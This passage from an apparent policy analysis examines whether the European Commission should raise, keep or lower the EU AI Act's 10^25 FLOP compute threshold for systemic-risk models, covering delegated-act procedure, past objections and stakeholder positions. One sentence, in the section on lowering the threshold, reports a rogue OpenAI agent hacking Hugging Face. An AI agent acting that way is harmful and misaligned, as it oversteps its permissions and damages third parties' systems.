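Revoking the Commission's delegated power would leave the threshold at its current level until Parliament and Council changed it by ordinary legislation. Revocation is therefore a poor way to punish the Commission for failing to update the threshold. It makes more sense for an institution that wants to keep the current threshold or no longer trusts the Commission to choose another.

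The Commission holds this power for a first five-year term that ends in the summer of 2029. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months earlier, by about 1 November 2028. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or Council opposes renewal at least three months before the term ends, by about 1 May 2029. Parliament would have to decide before it stops sitting for the European elections due in June 2029.

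Article 290 does not mention renewal, so it does not expressly set the majority needed to oppose renewal. In its 2011 opinion, the Council's Legal Service treated automatic renewal as part of the arrangements for the delegation, not as an additional control, and noted that the legislators could revoke the power at any time. This suggests that the majorities for revocation apply. It also means that the 2029 deadline adds little to Parliament and Council's existing powers beyond a report and a fixed occasion to discuss it.

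The European Parliament and Council had another such occasion in 2026, when they amended Article 97 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They replaced paragraphs 2, 3 and 6, which deal with the term of the delegated powers, revocation and objections, to add two new powers to the lists in those paragraphs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that one of these, in Article 2(13), allows the Commission to limit certain duties for high-risk AI systems where EU product law already provides equivalent protection. The other is in Article 30(2), in the part of the Act on the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

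Article 51(3) remains in all three lists on the AI Act Service Desk, and its term still runs from 1 August 2024. The two new powers have a separate term from 27 July 2026, so they come up for renewal in 2031. The three-month objection period and the possible extension are unchanged. Parliament and Council could have changed the Commission's power over the threshold when they amended Article 97, but they left it intact. Because the amendments only accommodated new powers, this is weak evidence that they endorse how the Commission has handled the threshold.

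### Objections in 2019 and 2022

Parliament came close to vetoing a Commission delegated act in July 2022, at least in its committees. The act, which Austria later challenged in court, included some gas and nuclear activities in the EU taxonomy, a classification of environmentally sustainable investments. According to EU Law Live, the committees responsible for economic affairs and the environment backed an objection and sent it to the full Parliament.

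The full Parliament rejected the objection to the taxonomy act by 328 votes to 278, with 33 abstentions (European Parliament, *Taxonomy*, 2022). The objection needed an absolute majority, which was 353 of Parliament's 705 members at the time. It would have failed under a simple majority too, although people sometimes cite the vote to show how hard an absolute majority is to reach. Not enough governments objected in the Council either. The deadline for objections passed at midnight on 11 July, according to Agence Europe's *EU taxonomy* (2022), and the act could apply from 1 January 2023.

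The Council showed in 2019 that it could reject an act quickly. On 13 February that year, the Commission submitted a list of 23 countries it considered high-risk for money laundering and terrorist financing. The objection period was one month. The Council of the EU's note *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 13.2.2019 supplementing Directive (EU) 2015/849* (2019) records that by 28 February, enough governments to block the list had said they would object, and by 1 March all of them intended to. Their main complaint was that the Commission had not drawn up the list transparently enough. They also wanted the listed countries to have a chance to respond.

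In a unanimous decision reported on europa.ba (2019), the Council formally rejected the list on 7 March, 22 days after receiving it. It could not add or remove individual countries. The next day Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, promised to work with member states on the method behind the list before presenting a new list, according to Agence Europe's *Commission to present a new copy of list of high-risk countries* (2019). The rejection thus gave governments a say in the next draft, which the Commission would still write.

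The connected-vehicle act is a better guide than a unanimous vote to what happens when governments disagree. In March 2019 the Commission adopted technical rules for vehicles that communicate with one another and with roadside equipment. Parliament's transport committee voted 16 to 11 to object, as Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt objection to delegated act* reported, but the full Parliament let the act through nine days later.

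Four governments in the Council had raised legal and technological concerns. On 3 May, with support from many others, they asked for a written opinion from the Legal Service and more time to study it. The Council extended the original 13 May deadline by two months. On 26 June, after the Legal Service had delivered its opinion, only seven governments said they intended to object, four supported the act and many were undecided. On 4 July their ambassadors found that the required majority had formed, according to another Council of the EU note, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019). The Council objected on 8 July, five days before the extended deadline, and its objection alone stopped the act, which Parliament had accepted.

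Three cases are too few to estimate how often objections succeed, particularly since controversial acts attract the most attention. They do suggest that a committee's support for an objection doesn't reliably predict how the full Parliament will vote, since committees backed objections in 2019 and 2022 that the plenary did not adopt. They also show that the Council can block an act in practice, even though it needs a higher majority.

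In one case, governments in the Council objected mainly to the Commission's process, and in the other they turned against the act after raising legal doubts and taking legal advice. A plain increase to 10^26, with a published explanation and proper consultation, would give them little reason to object on either ground, especially as EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold. A formula that moved the threshold automatically, or a benchmark score that created a new presumption, would be more open to objection. Governments could ask the Legal Service whether Article 51(3) permits it and use the three-month extension to wait for the answer.

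## The case for raising the threshold, once or by a rule

Supporters of a higher threshold can point to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones. By that definition, the systemic-risk class should contain the leading models of the day and their close rivals. A fixed threshold soon stops matching that group if the leaders' training runs keep growing. Every year more models pass 10^25 FLOP, and more of them are well behind the frontier. The AI Office then has to divide its attention among models that the negotiators of 2023 would hardly have called the most advanced.

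The Commission could raise the threshold once, for example to 10^26 FLOP, or set up a way to adjust it repeatedly. The reasons for raising it once are hard to separate from the reasons for continuing to raise it.

### How a fixed number falls behind

Training compute for notable AI models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. More chips, faster chips and longer training runs each contributed a similar share of the growth. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical ways to monitor and control AI chips, Ansari (2026) gives a similar rate for frontier systems, a doubling about every six months.

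*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. If that was roughly the size of the largest run at the end of 2023, and growth continued at the earlier rate, the largest run would have grown as follows.

| End of year | Largest run, growing 4-fold a year (FLOP) | Largest run, growing 5-fold a year (FLOP) | 10^25 as a percentage of the largest run |
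|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 50 |
| 2024 | 8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 | 10 to 12.5 |
| 2025 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 to 3 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

These are projections, since developers seldom report their training compute, and growth may have slowed. But even if compute had doubled only half as often as assumed, the largest training run would by now have used more than ten times the threshold.

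The growth also makes the presumption less reliable. Providers can escape the extra duties only "exceptionally", which suits a threshold that correctly classifies nearly every model above it. If most of those models were a generation or two behind the leaders, exceptions would become the norm, and the AI Office would have to handle disputes about classification, leaving it less time to evaluate the strongest models.

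Belfield defends compute thresholds partly because they put little burden on the industry as a whole. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, each does them once or twice a year, and compliance costs a small fraction of what they spend on development. This is a good defence of a threshold near the frontier, but it gets weaker as smaller developers become able to afford 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold covering a broad range of models could impede market access and innovation, particularly for smaller developers and for research institutions that use their models outside research.

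Older models may still be dangerous, because a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack in 2024 can still do so after other companies have trained larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that risk can fall while capability stays the same, because society adapts and newer AI models help to defend against older ones. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use stronger models to find and fix weaknesses, but less so for harms that have no ready defence. The case for raising the threshold is therefore stronger if the class is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, as the Act's definition suggests, than if it is meant to contain every model above some fixed level of danger.

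### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The most detailed proposal comes from a study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla. It is one of six studies from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran in close collaboration with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The centre's editors state that the recommendations are the authors' opinion and not the Commission's position. The study is still more than an ordinary outside submission because, according to Out-Law, the Commission said in March 2025 that the AI Office would draw on the centre's research when it clarified how it would classify models.

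Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the present threshold would capture too many models, including previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think regulators should use training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They consider it poorly suited to tracking a fixed level of capability over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. Lowering the threshold to keep up would also capture many older models, so Erben and colleagues would do this only as a last resort.

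They are less certain about the number than their recommendation suggests. They write that there is no immediate clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if regulators want to cover a broader range of models. They also leave the Commission to choose whether to use the threshold to learn what is coming, by examining the first models to reach a new scale, or to try to cover all models with a given level of capability. Their recommendation serves the first purpose, while the second would require the Commission to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

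They also assume that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, though they acknowledge that efficiency is hard to measure at the frontier. If efficiency gains overtook the growth in compute, one of the most advanced models could fall below a threshold that had risen with the largest training runs. Belfield similarly says that the case for compute-based regulation in general would be much weaker after a large algorithmic improvement or if the scaling laws broke down.

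A single increase is also a poor way to meet a target of 10 to 20 models. At four- to five-fold annual growth, the largest training runs become ten times larger in 17 to 20 months. If 10^25 was the right threshold in December 2023, 10^26 was the equivalent by the summer of 2025. On the projection above, one tenth of the largest run would be between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. A delegated act that set the threshold at 10^26 in 2027 might therefore already be out of date under the reasoning used to justify it.

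Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with technical experts. The reviews would cover how many models the threshold captured, how much more capable recent models had become, and new evidence on algorithmic efficiency.

### Methods of keeping the threshold current

One of the study's three methods of updating the threshold is a dynamic threshold, which follows the scale of frontier models by a rule, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The adjustment is automatic, but developers would find it harder to plan, and leading companies could disclose information selectively to influence the result. The study's most serious objection is that a threshold tied to the largest runs may miss models that reach similar capabilities with less compute.

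With regular reviews, officials would reconsider the threshold once or twice a year after consulting industry and technical experts. They could weigh factors that a formula leaves out, such as evaluation findings about risk and how many models they have the staff to examine. However, providers would know the dates and could time their development or disclosures around them. An important advance might also come just after a review, and officials would not consider it until the next one.

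The interval between reviews affects where officials would set the threshold. Erben and colleagues expect the compute of frontier runs to roughly double over six months. Suppose the largest run at the time of a review used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and officials wanted the threshold to be one tenth of the largest run. They could choose 5 × 10^25, which would meet that target at first but be only a twentieth of the largest run by the next review six months later. Or they could choose 10^26, which would be too high at first but meet the target by the next review. Either way, they would rely partly on a forecast.

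The remaining method is ongoing assessment, in which an expert body such as a scientific panel or a dedicated office follows the technology continuously and can prompt a change at any time. It responds fastest, but it needs a permanent staff and rules to keep the body transparent and accountable. A sudden adjustment might subject providers to assessments they had not expected. Providers could also try to influence the timing of adjustments by disclosing capabilities they did not intend to deploy.

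Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment by a dedicated regulatory body. They think the expertise it would build up and its ability to react quickly probably outweigh the uncertainty for the market. They call for reviews twice a year, with the body monitoring developments between them and able to call an extra one. They also suggest that an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs and a minimum period between adjustments could supplement this approach.

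The Commission could review the threshold twice a year, with the AI Office carrying out the assessment, but it would struggle to change the threshold that often. Each change would need a delegated act, which would normally take about four months after the draft was ready, or seven with an extension, counting public feedback and the objection period. One change could therefore still be under scrutiny when the next review began. The Commission also has no emergency procedure for changing the threshold.

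Developers also need warning of changes, because training runs typically take two to six months and the threshold could change during a run. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, based on the observed growth in compute. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP today, the range for a year from now would be about 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. A company could then see that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would probably be above the threshold if released this year and below it if released next year. This is useful to know, but it might also tempt the company to delay the release.

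### Setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest run

A dynamic threshold is the most ambitious proposal for an increase, because the Commission would not have to revisit the threshold every year or two. Under a rule setting it at one-tenth of the largest known training run, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25, and a later run of 2 × 10^27 would raise it to 2 × 10^26. It is doubtful whether the Commission could lawfully adopt such a rule by delegated act.

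Suppose a provider commits in January, while the lower of these thresholds applies, to a six-month training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The full run will use more than twice the threshold, so the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks and begins to prepare its evaluations and security measures. By the end of March, the run has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which already exceeds the threshold. In April, another company announces its run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, so the first provider's model will finish at 60 per cent of it, and the presumption no longer triggers the duties for which the provider has prepared.

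A correction could do more harm. If the other company's run turned out to have used only 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would fall to 10^26 and the first provider's model would be above it again, perhaps a few weeks before release and after the provider had cancelled its preparations. Such an error could be made honestly. Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of the same run can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, and any error in the estimate for the largest run would change the threshold by the same factor.

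The Commission could reduce this problem by fixing each model's threshold on the day its training began. The provider in the example would then keep the threshold of 5 × 10^25 throughout and could plan accordingly. However, this would treat identical models unequally. A competitor that began an identical run in May would fall outside the presumption, even though the two models might come out within months of each other.

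The formula would also give one company influence over its competitors' duties. Suppose the company with the run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP also has a smaller model of 1.5 × 10^26. Publishing the larger figure would take that smaller model, and every other model between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, out of the presumption. The company's largest model would be above the threshold either way. If the company preferred to leave its competitors with the heavier duties, it could keep the figure unpublished for as long as possible. The Commission might learn the figure from a notification, but it would then have to move everyone's threshold based on information the company considered confidential.

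A formula based on several runs would be harder to influence. Suppose the five largest runs had each used 5 × 10^26 FLOP before one company completed its run of 2 × 10^27. The median of the top five would still be 5 × 10^26, and the threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 until at least two more companies completed larger runs. Erben and colleagues suggest another version, in which the threshold follows the overall growth trend of frontier models. No single announcement would move it much, but it could diverge from the compute companies actually use. If the largest run stayed at 2 × 10^27 while the threshold kept rising from 2 × 10^26 at the old rate, the threshold would reach the largest run in about a year and a half, and from then on the presumption would apply to no model.

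None of these formulas guarantees a class of 10 to 20 models. The one-tenth rule fixes how far behind the leader a model may be, which is 17 to 20 months at the earlier growth rate. The number of models within that range depends on the competition. If one company is far ahead, its models may be almost the only ones in the class, but if a dozen companies each release several models of similar size, the class could include dozens. The Commission could instead set the threshold at the compute of, say, the fifteenth-largest model, but it would then need reliable figures for at least fifteen models.

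These difficulties count against automatic adjustment more than against regular increases. The Commission could use the one-tenth calculation as a starting point in each review, correct it for doubtful figures, and then propose a fixed number. It would lose the convenience of a formula, but developers would know the threshold in advance, and no company could change it just by making an announcement.

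### Who has asked for a change

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, part of its contribution to an EU simplification package, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators for systemic-risk models by 2 August of that year, when providers' duties would begin. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported no target number. France also wanted the Commission to concentrate on applying existing law and refrain from new legislation. A delegated act would fit that request, since it would change the threshold without reopening the Act. The French economy ministry was also trying to promote AI start-ups such as Mistral AI.

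By July 2025, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. That autumn, in a letter on the EU's digital laws, the German government proposed a broader change, revising the criteria for high-impact capabilities to cover more than computing power, as reported in heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. This proposal is compatible with a higher threshold, but a government could support it without wanting any particular number.

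Bertuzzi named Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Given the French and German demands, revising the threshold probably meant raising it, but Bertuzzi does not specify. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so the experts may have wanted a clearer or easier way to do so.

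Industry has made the most explicit request. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called on the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025. It described the current threshold as too blunt and likely to cover less capable models than the legislators had intended. The paper bears no company's name, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2024).

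Microsoft's preferred date was unrealistic because it left less than half of the normal objection period. Microsoft also asked the Commission not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. That would have lowered the compute totals of models trained partly on such data, which would have had a similar effect to raising the threshold.

In *AI Act Simplification* (2025), Bitkom, a German digital industry association that represents more than 2,200 companies, says it expects any compute threshold to become outdated quickly. It wants the Commission to reassess the systemic-risk threshold every six months, the same interval that Erben and colleagues recommend. Bitkom did not ask for a specific number, and in the longer term it would prefer a more direct assessment of dangerous capabilities to complement or replace compute.

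There is thus wide agreement that the threshold needs attention, but much less on what it should become. Several parties have a commercial interest in a higher threshold, or speak for countries whose companies do, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely. But Erben and colleagues reached the same figure as Microsoft in a study for the Commission's own science service. The Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025, and it preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law. By April 2026 the Commission was still uncommitted, and Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

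### The same figure in the United States

Regulators in the United States have used 10^26 FLOP from the start. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that level, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislators adopted the same figure in their 2025 law on frontier AI, which imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislators also used it in the RAISE Act, passed the same year.

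If the EU adopted 10^26 too, a developer could treat roughly the same models as frontier models in the EU and the US. The match would be imperfect because the laws impose different duties and count different operations. California's figure, for example, includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

Adopting the American threshold of 10^26 would also obscure a difference in purpose. American officials chose a level that would give them notice of the next generation of models, and in September 2024 Belfield described it as larger than any training run yet carried out. The EU's negotiators chose a level that the leading models of 2023 had probably already passed. If the Commission adopted 10^26 now, it would be taking on a figure that is itself dated. Belfield noted that the American threshold, too, was supposed to rise over time so that it affected only a small number of frontier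 systems.

### Capable models below a higher threshold

The obvious objection is that a higher threshold would exclude capable models from the presumption of systemic risk if their developers had trained them with relatively little compute, as DeepSeek did. As training methods improve, more such models will appear between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude all of them.

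Supporters of an increase can reply that the European Commission could still designate models that fall below a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues conclude that classification by threshold "does not need to be perfect" for this reason. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier made the same point to Out-Law, whose lawyers thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a popular model like DeepSeek's whether or not it passed the threshold. A sufficiently efficient developer can already stay below 10^25 FLOP, but with a higher threshold, more models would be covered only if the Commission designated them.

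The AI Office would have some means of finding such models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally document their training compute, training time and design, and hand this information over on request, even for models far below the threshold. But the Act exempts certain free and open-source models from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. The AI Office might therefore have to rely more on public information and its own tests for developers that release their models openly, as DeepSeek did.

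Designation also tends to come later. Under the present threshold, a provider planning a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP knows before training starts that it will have to notify the Commission. If the threshold were 10^26, the provider would have to notify only if it recognised that the model met the capability test, and it might not know that until the model was finished. The Commission might first hear of the model when the public did, and would have to gather evidence while people were already using it.

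Raising the threshold would shift work from providers to the AI Office, which would have to justify designating any model below the new threshold. This seems manageable for a handful of unusually efficient models, and is probably a better use of the office's time than supervising every model above 10^25 FLOP. If there were dozens, the staff shortage that makes a higher threshold attractive would also limit how many the office could designate.

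## The case for leaving the number alone or lowering it

Even if the 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date, the Commission could leave it alone until it has more experience of enforcing the rules, or lower it because developers can now reach a given level of capability with less compute. No government, member of Parliament, academic, civil society group or smaller provider appears to have publicly advocated either option. Anyone making either case has to start from the Act's wording, the Commission's explanations of it and passing remarks by officials and lawyers.

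Some campaigners come close to arguing for leaving the threshold alone, but what they demand is enforcement. In November 2026, three non-profit organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they want the Commission to enforce the frontier rules in full and the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. Uuk mentions no request to keep, raise or lower the threshold.

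### Reasons to wait

The Commission has to amend the threshold only "when necessary", a condition it repeated in its 2026 questions and answers on general-purpose models. The legislators were stricter about Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a yearly review of that list as an obligation but gives no interval for reviewing the threshold.

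The evidence is also mixed, as Regnier acknowledged to Out-Law when he mentioned both the many models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, and DeepSeek's efficiency, which is a reason to lower it. If officials cannot tell which matters more, they might reasonably leave the number where it is. But the two developments do not offset each other, because they concern different models. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, it can still catch a mediocre model trained inefficiently with 3 × 10^25 and miss an excellent one trained with 8 × 10^24.

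Providers have planned around 10^25. A company preparing a training run for 2027 has probably already worked out whether the model will be above the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of how regulators combine adaptability with legal predictability. But predictability is a much better argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. Raising it would mean that some companies had wasted money preparing for the extra duties, whereas lowering it could force a company halfway through a training run to arrange evaluations, security and incident reporting it never budgeted for.

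Changing the threshold would also affect companies that modify other developers' models. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that compute and the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the threshold, currently about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This cutoff would rise to 3.3 × 10^25 if the threshold were raised to 10^26, and fall to 10^24 if the threshold were lowered to 3 × 10^24.

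Finally, the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. After a year or so of using them, it should know how many providers have notified models, how many have contested their classification and on what evidence, and whether the extra duties have produced useful information about models well behind the frontier. It cannot learn these things from outside estimates of training compute. This is a reasonable case for a short delay, if the Commission collects the figures and sets a date for acting on them.

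### Contesting a classification

Another argument for waiting is that providers can already contest the classification if the threshold catches their model without good reason, and that doing so gets easier as frontier models improve. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could probably make its case with ordinary test results.

Contesting a classification brings relief slowly, because the extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the challenge. The Commission explained in the questions and answers on its guidelines that if it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end only when the provider is told of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, its provider contests the classification within two weeks, and the Commission accepts the arguments on 1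 September. The provider has had the extra duties for six months, and if it wanted to release the model in June, it had to prepare on the assumption that its challenge would fail.

Developers of open models lose more by passing 10^25 FLOP. In addition to taking on the extra duties, they lose their exemptions from some documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. This applies even to a small developer whose model is far behind the leading ones.

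Each successful challenge also applies to only one model. The Commission has to assess the evidence case by case, and it may attach conditions under which it would reconsider. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models exceed the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, and most of their providers bring challenges, the unit could face nearly one dispute per staff member.

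These costs are still small for the oldest models. The European Commission confirmed on its code of practice page, last updated in July 2026, that providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models marketed before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission also treats later versions that the same provider builds from the same large pre-training run as the same model, so some releases under new names may also get the extra time. The costs of waiting rise noticeably when that period ends. To relieve these providers in time by delegated act, the Commission would need a draft ready by about the start of April 2027, or the start of January if Parliament or Council extended the objection period.

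### The Commission's record since 2025

The Commission has in practice kept the threshold, apparently without announcing a decision to do so. In spring 2025, while the Joint Research Centre's study was still under way, the Commission wrote that it could adjust the value, add thresholds, or do both. That July it published its guidelines on general-purpose models, which kept 10^25, and stated in the accompanying questions and answers that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". At the end of the month, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would use the 18 September meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their application of the Act, to brief governments on its plan to update the threshold.

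The Board does not seem to have met that day. The European Commission lists no Board meetings between June and 24 October 2025. At the October meeting, members heard an update on the first months of the rules on general-purpose models, according to a summary republished by ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology. The update may have covered the threshold.

The Board had met five more times by the end of November 2026. The European Commission's summary of the 20 March session, *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), lists the labelling of AI-generated content, progress on the Omnibus and unspecified "other updates" on implementation. Three weeks after that session, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a new threshold.

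That spring, the AI Office published its questions and answers on general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. In them, the office repeated that the European Commission "shall adjust" the threshold when necessary, but gave no date or number. In May, the Commission said the threshold was under review.

In June, the Board discussed a technological sovereignty package and the final version of the labelling code, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. It met again on 17 September and 18 November. The threshold could naturally have come up in November, when the agenda included a review of technological developments, but Uuk's account of the meeting does not mention it. The next meeting is due in early March 2027.

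Short public summaries leave things out, and officials can consult governments outside the Board. But more than a year after the planned briefing, the Commission appears to have published no draft, target number or deadline. A company deciding how large a model to train in 2027 therefore knows only that the number might change. This weakens the argument from predictability, because a threshold under indefinite review is not much easier to plan around than one that changes on known dates.

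### Why the Omnibus left the threshold alone

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because it wanted the AI Office to oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models. But in its summary of the measures, the Commission listed no change to how it would classify the models themselves.

The most likely explanation for the threshold's absence from the Omnibus is a preference, reported by Bertuzzi in July 2025, for keeping it separate from the wider simplification of digital law. The Commission could already change the number by delegated act. Including it in the Omnibus would have invited Parliament and the Council to negotiate over the number, and perhaps over the definition of high-impact capabilities too.

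Negotiators were also short of time because they wanted to postpone duties for high-risk systems before those duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments. Denmark wanted a targeted extension of deadlines to remain the main objective, and Finland opposed additions, such as new prohibited practices, that might complicate and delay the talks. The same reasoning would have counted against reopening the threshold, though neither government was discussing it in those remarks.

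The subject may still have come up. Germany asked for new criteria for high-impact capabilities in autumn 2025, and its comments on the Omnibus referred to a position paper of 23 October that year. If any government or member of Parliament proposed a change to Article 51, the proposal failed. On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted only one amendment, a compromise that reflected its agreement with the Council, according to a note by the Council of the European Union. The negotiators do not appear to have explained publicly why they left the threshold out.

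### Lowering the threshold to follow capability

The case for a lower threshold rests on a different aim. Suppose regulators want to catch every model that reaches a particular dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help a novice break into company networks, however far ahead the leading models are. The threshold then has to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to reach that level:

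T = T₀ / g^t

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves each year. A capability that required 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would require 10^25 / 2^3, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, by the end of 2026. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the capability required, and the presumption would not apply because the model would be below the 10^25 threshold.

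The Commission could not follow this rule for long. At the same rate, the threshold would fall to 10^23 FLOP after about 6.6 years, in the summer of 2030, and the Act's two tiers would merge. This would happen sooner if progress were faster.

A fixed level of danger also fits badly with the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A legally better argument for lowering the threshold is that the most advanced models might need less compute. If a dozen developers each used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matched the leading models, those dozen models would have high-impact capabilities by the Act's definition, and a threshold of 10^25 would no longer reflect the state of the art.

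Regnier's remark about DeepSeek hinted at lowering the threshold. Out-Law's lawyers wrote that a reduction would reflect DeepSeek's impact and its likely effect on other developers trying to cut their costs, but they presented this as an option, not a recommendation. As long as such developers are rare, the Commission can designate their models one at a time.

A lower threshold would oblige more providers to notify the Commission, which now has to find capable models below 10^25 FLOP by itself before it can designate them. Under Article 51(1), a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. The Commission took a more lenient position in its 2026 questions and answers, where it wrote that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their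 model.

Events in 2026 made the underlying worry more pressing. Stan reported that, days before enforcement began, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The signatories of the November letter argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. But leading companies trained these models, almost certainly with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so a lower threshold would not have affected them. A lower threshold would matter if smaller developers reproduced the same abilities with less than 10^25 FLOP a year or two later.

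### Older models under a lower threshold

Erben and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would capture older models. Training compute does not measure how well a developer used it, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 is probably much weaker than one trained with the same amount in 2026. Any threshold low enough to capture the newer model would also capture the older one, whose provider would have to take on the extra duties, or contest them, for a product that may be close to retirement.

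The Commission might avoid this by applying a lower threshold only to models whose training began after a certain date. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule. It would treat two models with the same training compute differently, but the better methods used to train the later model would be a reason to do so. The Commission would still have to choose a new date and a new number each time methods improved.

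A lower threshold could cover many more models. In July 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover only some of these models. Covering all of them would mean six to nine models for each of the evaluation unit's 36 staff, even using the 2025 count. Many of the additional providers would also be smaller companies than those the Act now covers.

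A reduction would probably also meet resistance in the Council, because France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold. To block it, however, they would need 18 other governments to join them.

The Commission could get part of the benefit without a delegated act by revising its questions and answers to say that it expects a notification from any provider whose model matches the most advanced ones, even below 10^25 FLOP. That would bring its guidance closer to Article 51(1) and would not affect older, weaker models. However, providers would have to assess their own models, and some would have an incentive to understate the models' capabilities.

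## The case for adding or substituting other measures

Raising or lowering the threshold changes how many models it covers, but the selection still depends on training compute. Some critics think a compute threshold at any level would select the wrong models, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do, how many people use them and how much harm they could cause. These critics would add or substitute other measures, such as benchmark scores, user numbers or the size of the developer. A regulator choosing among these measures also has to consider when each figure becomes known, who can check it and how easily a company could manipulate it.

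### The 2024 dispute over compute

In May 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. (Heim later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study of the same name.) But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and did not want regulators to use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. They thought crossing a threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and that the results should determine the precautions.

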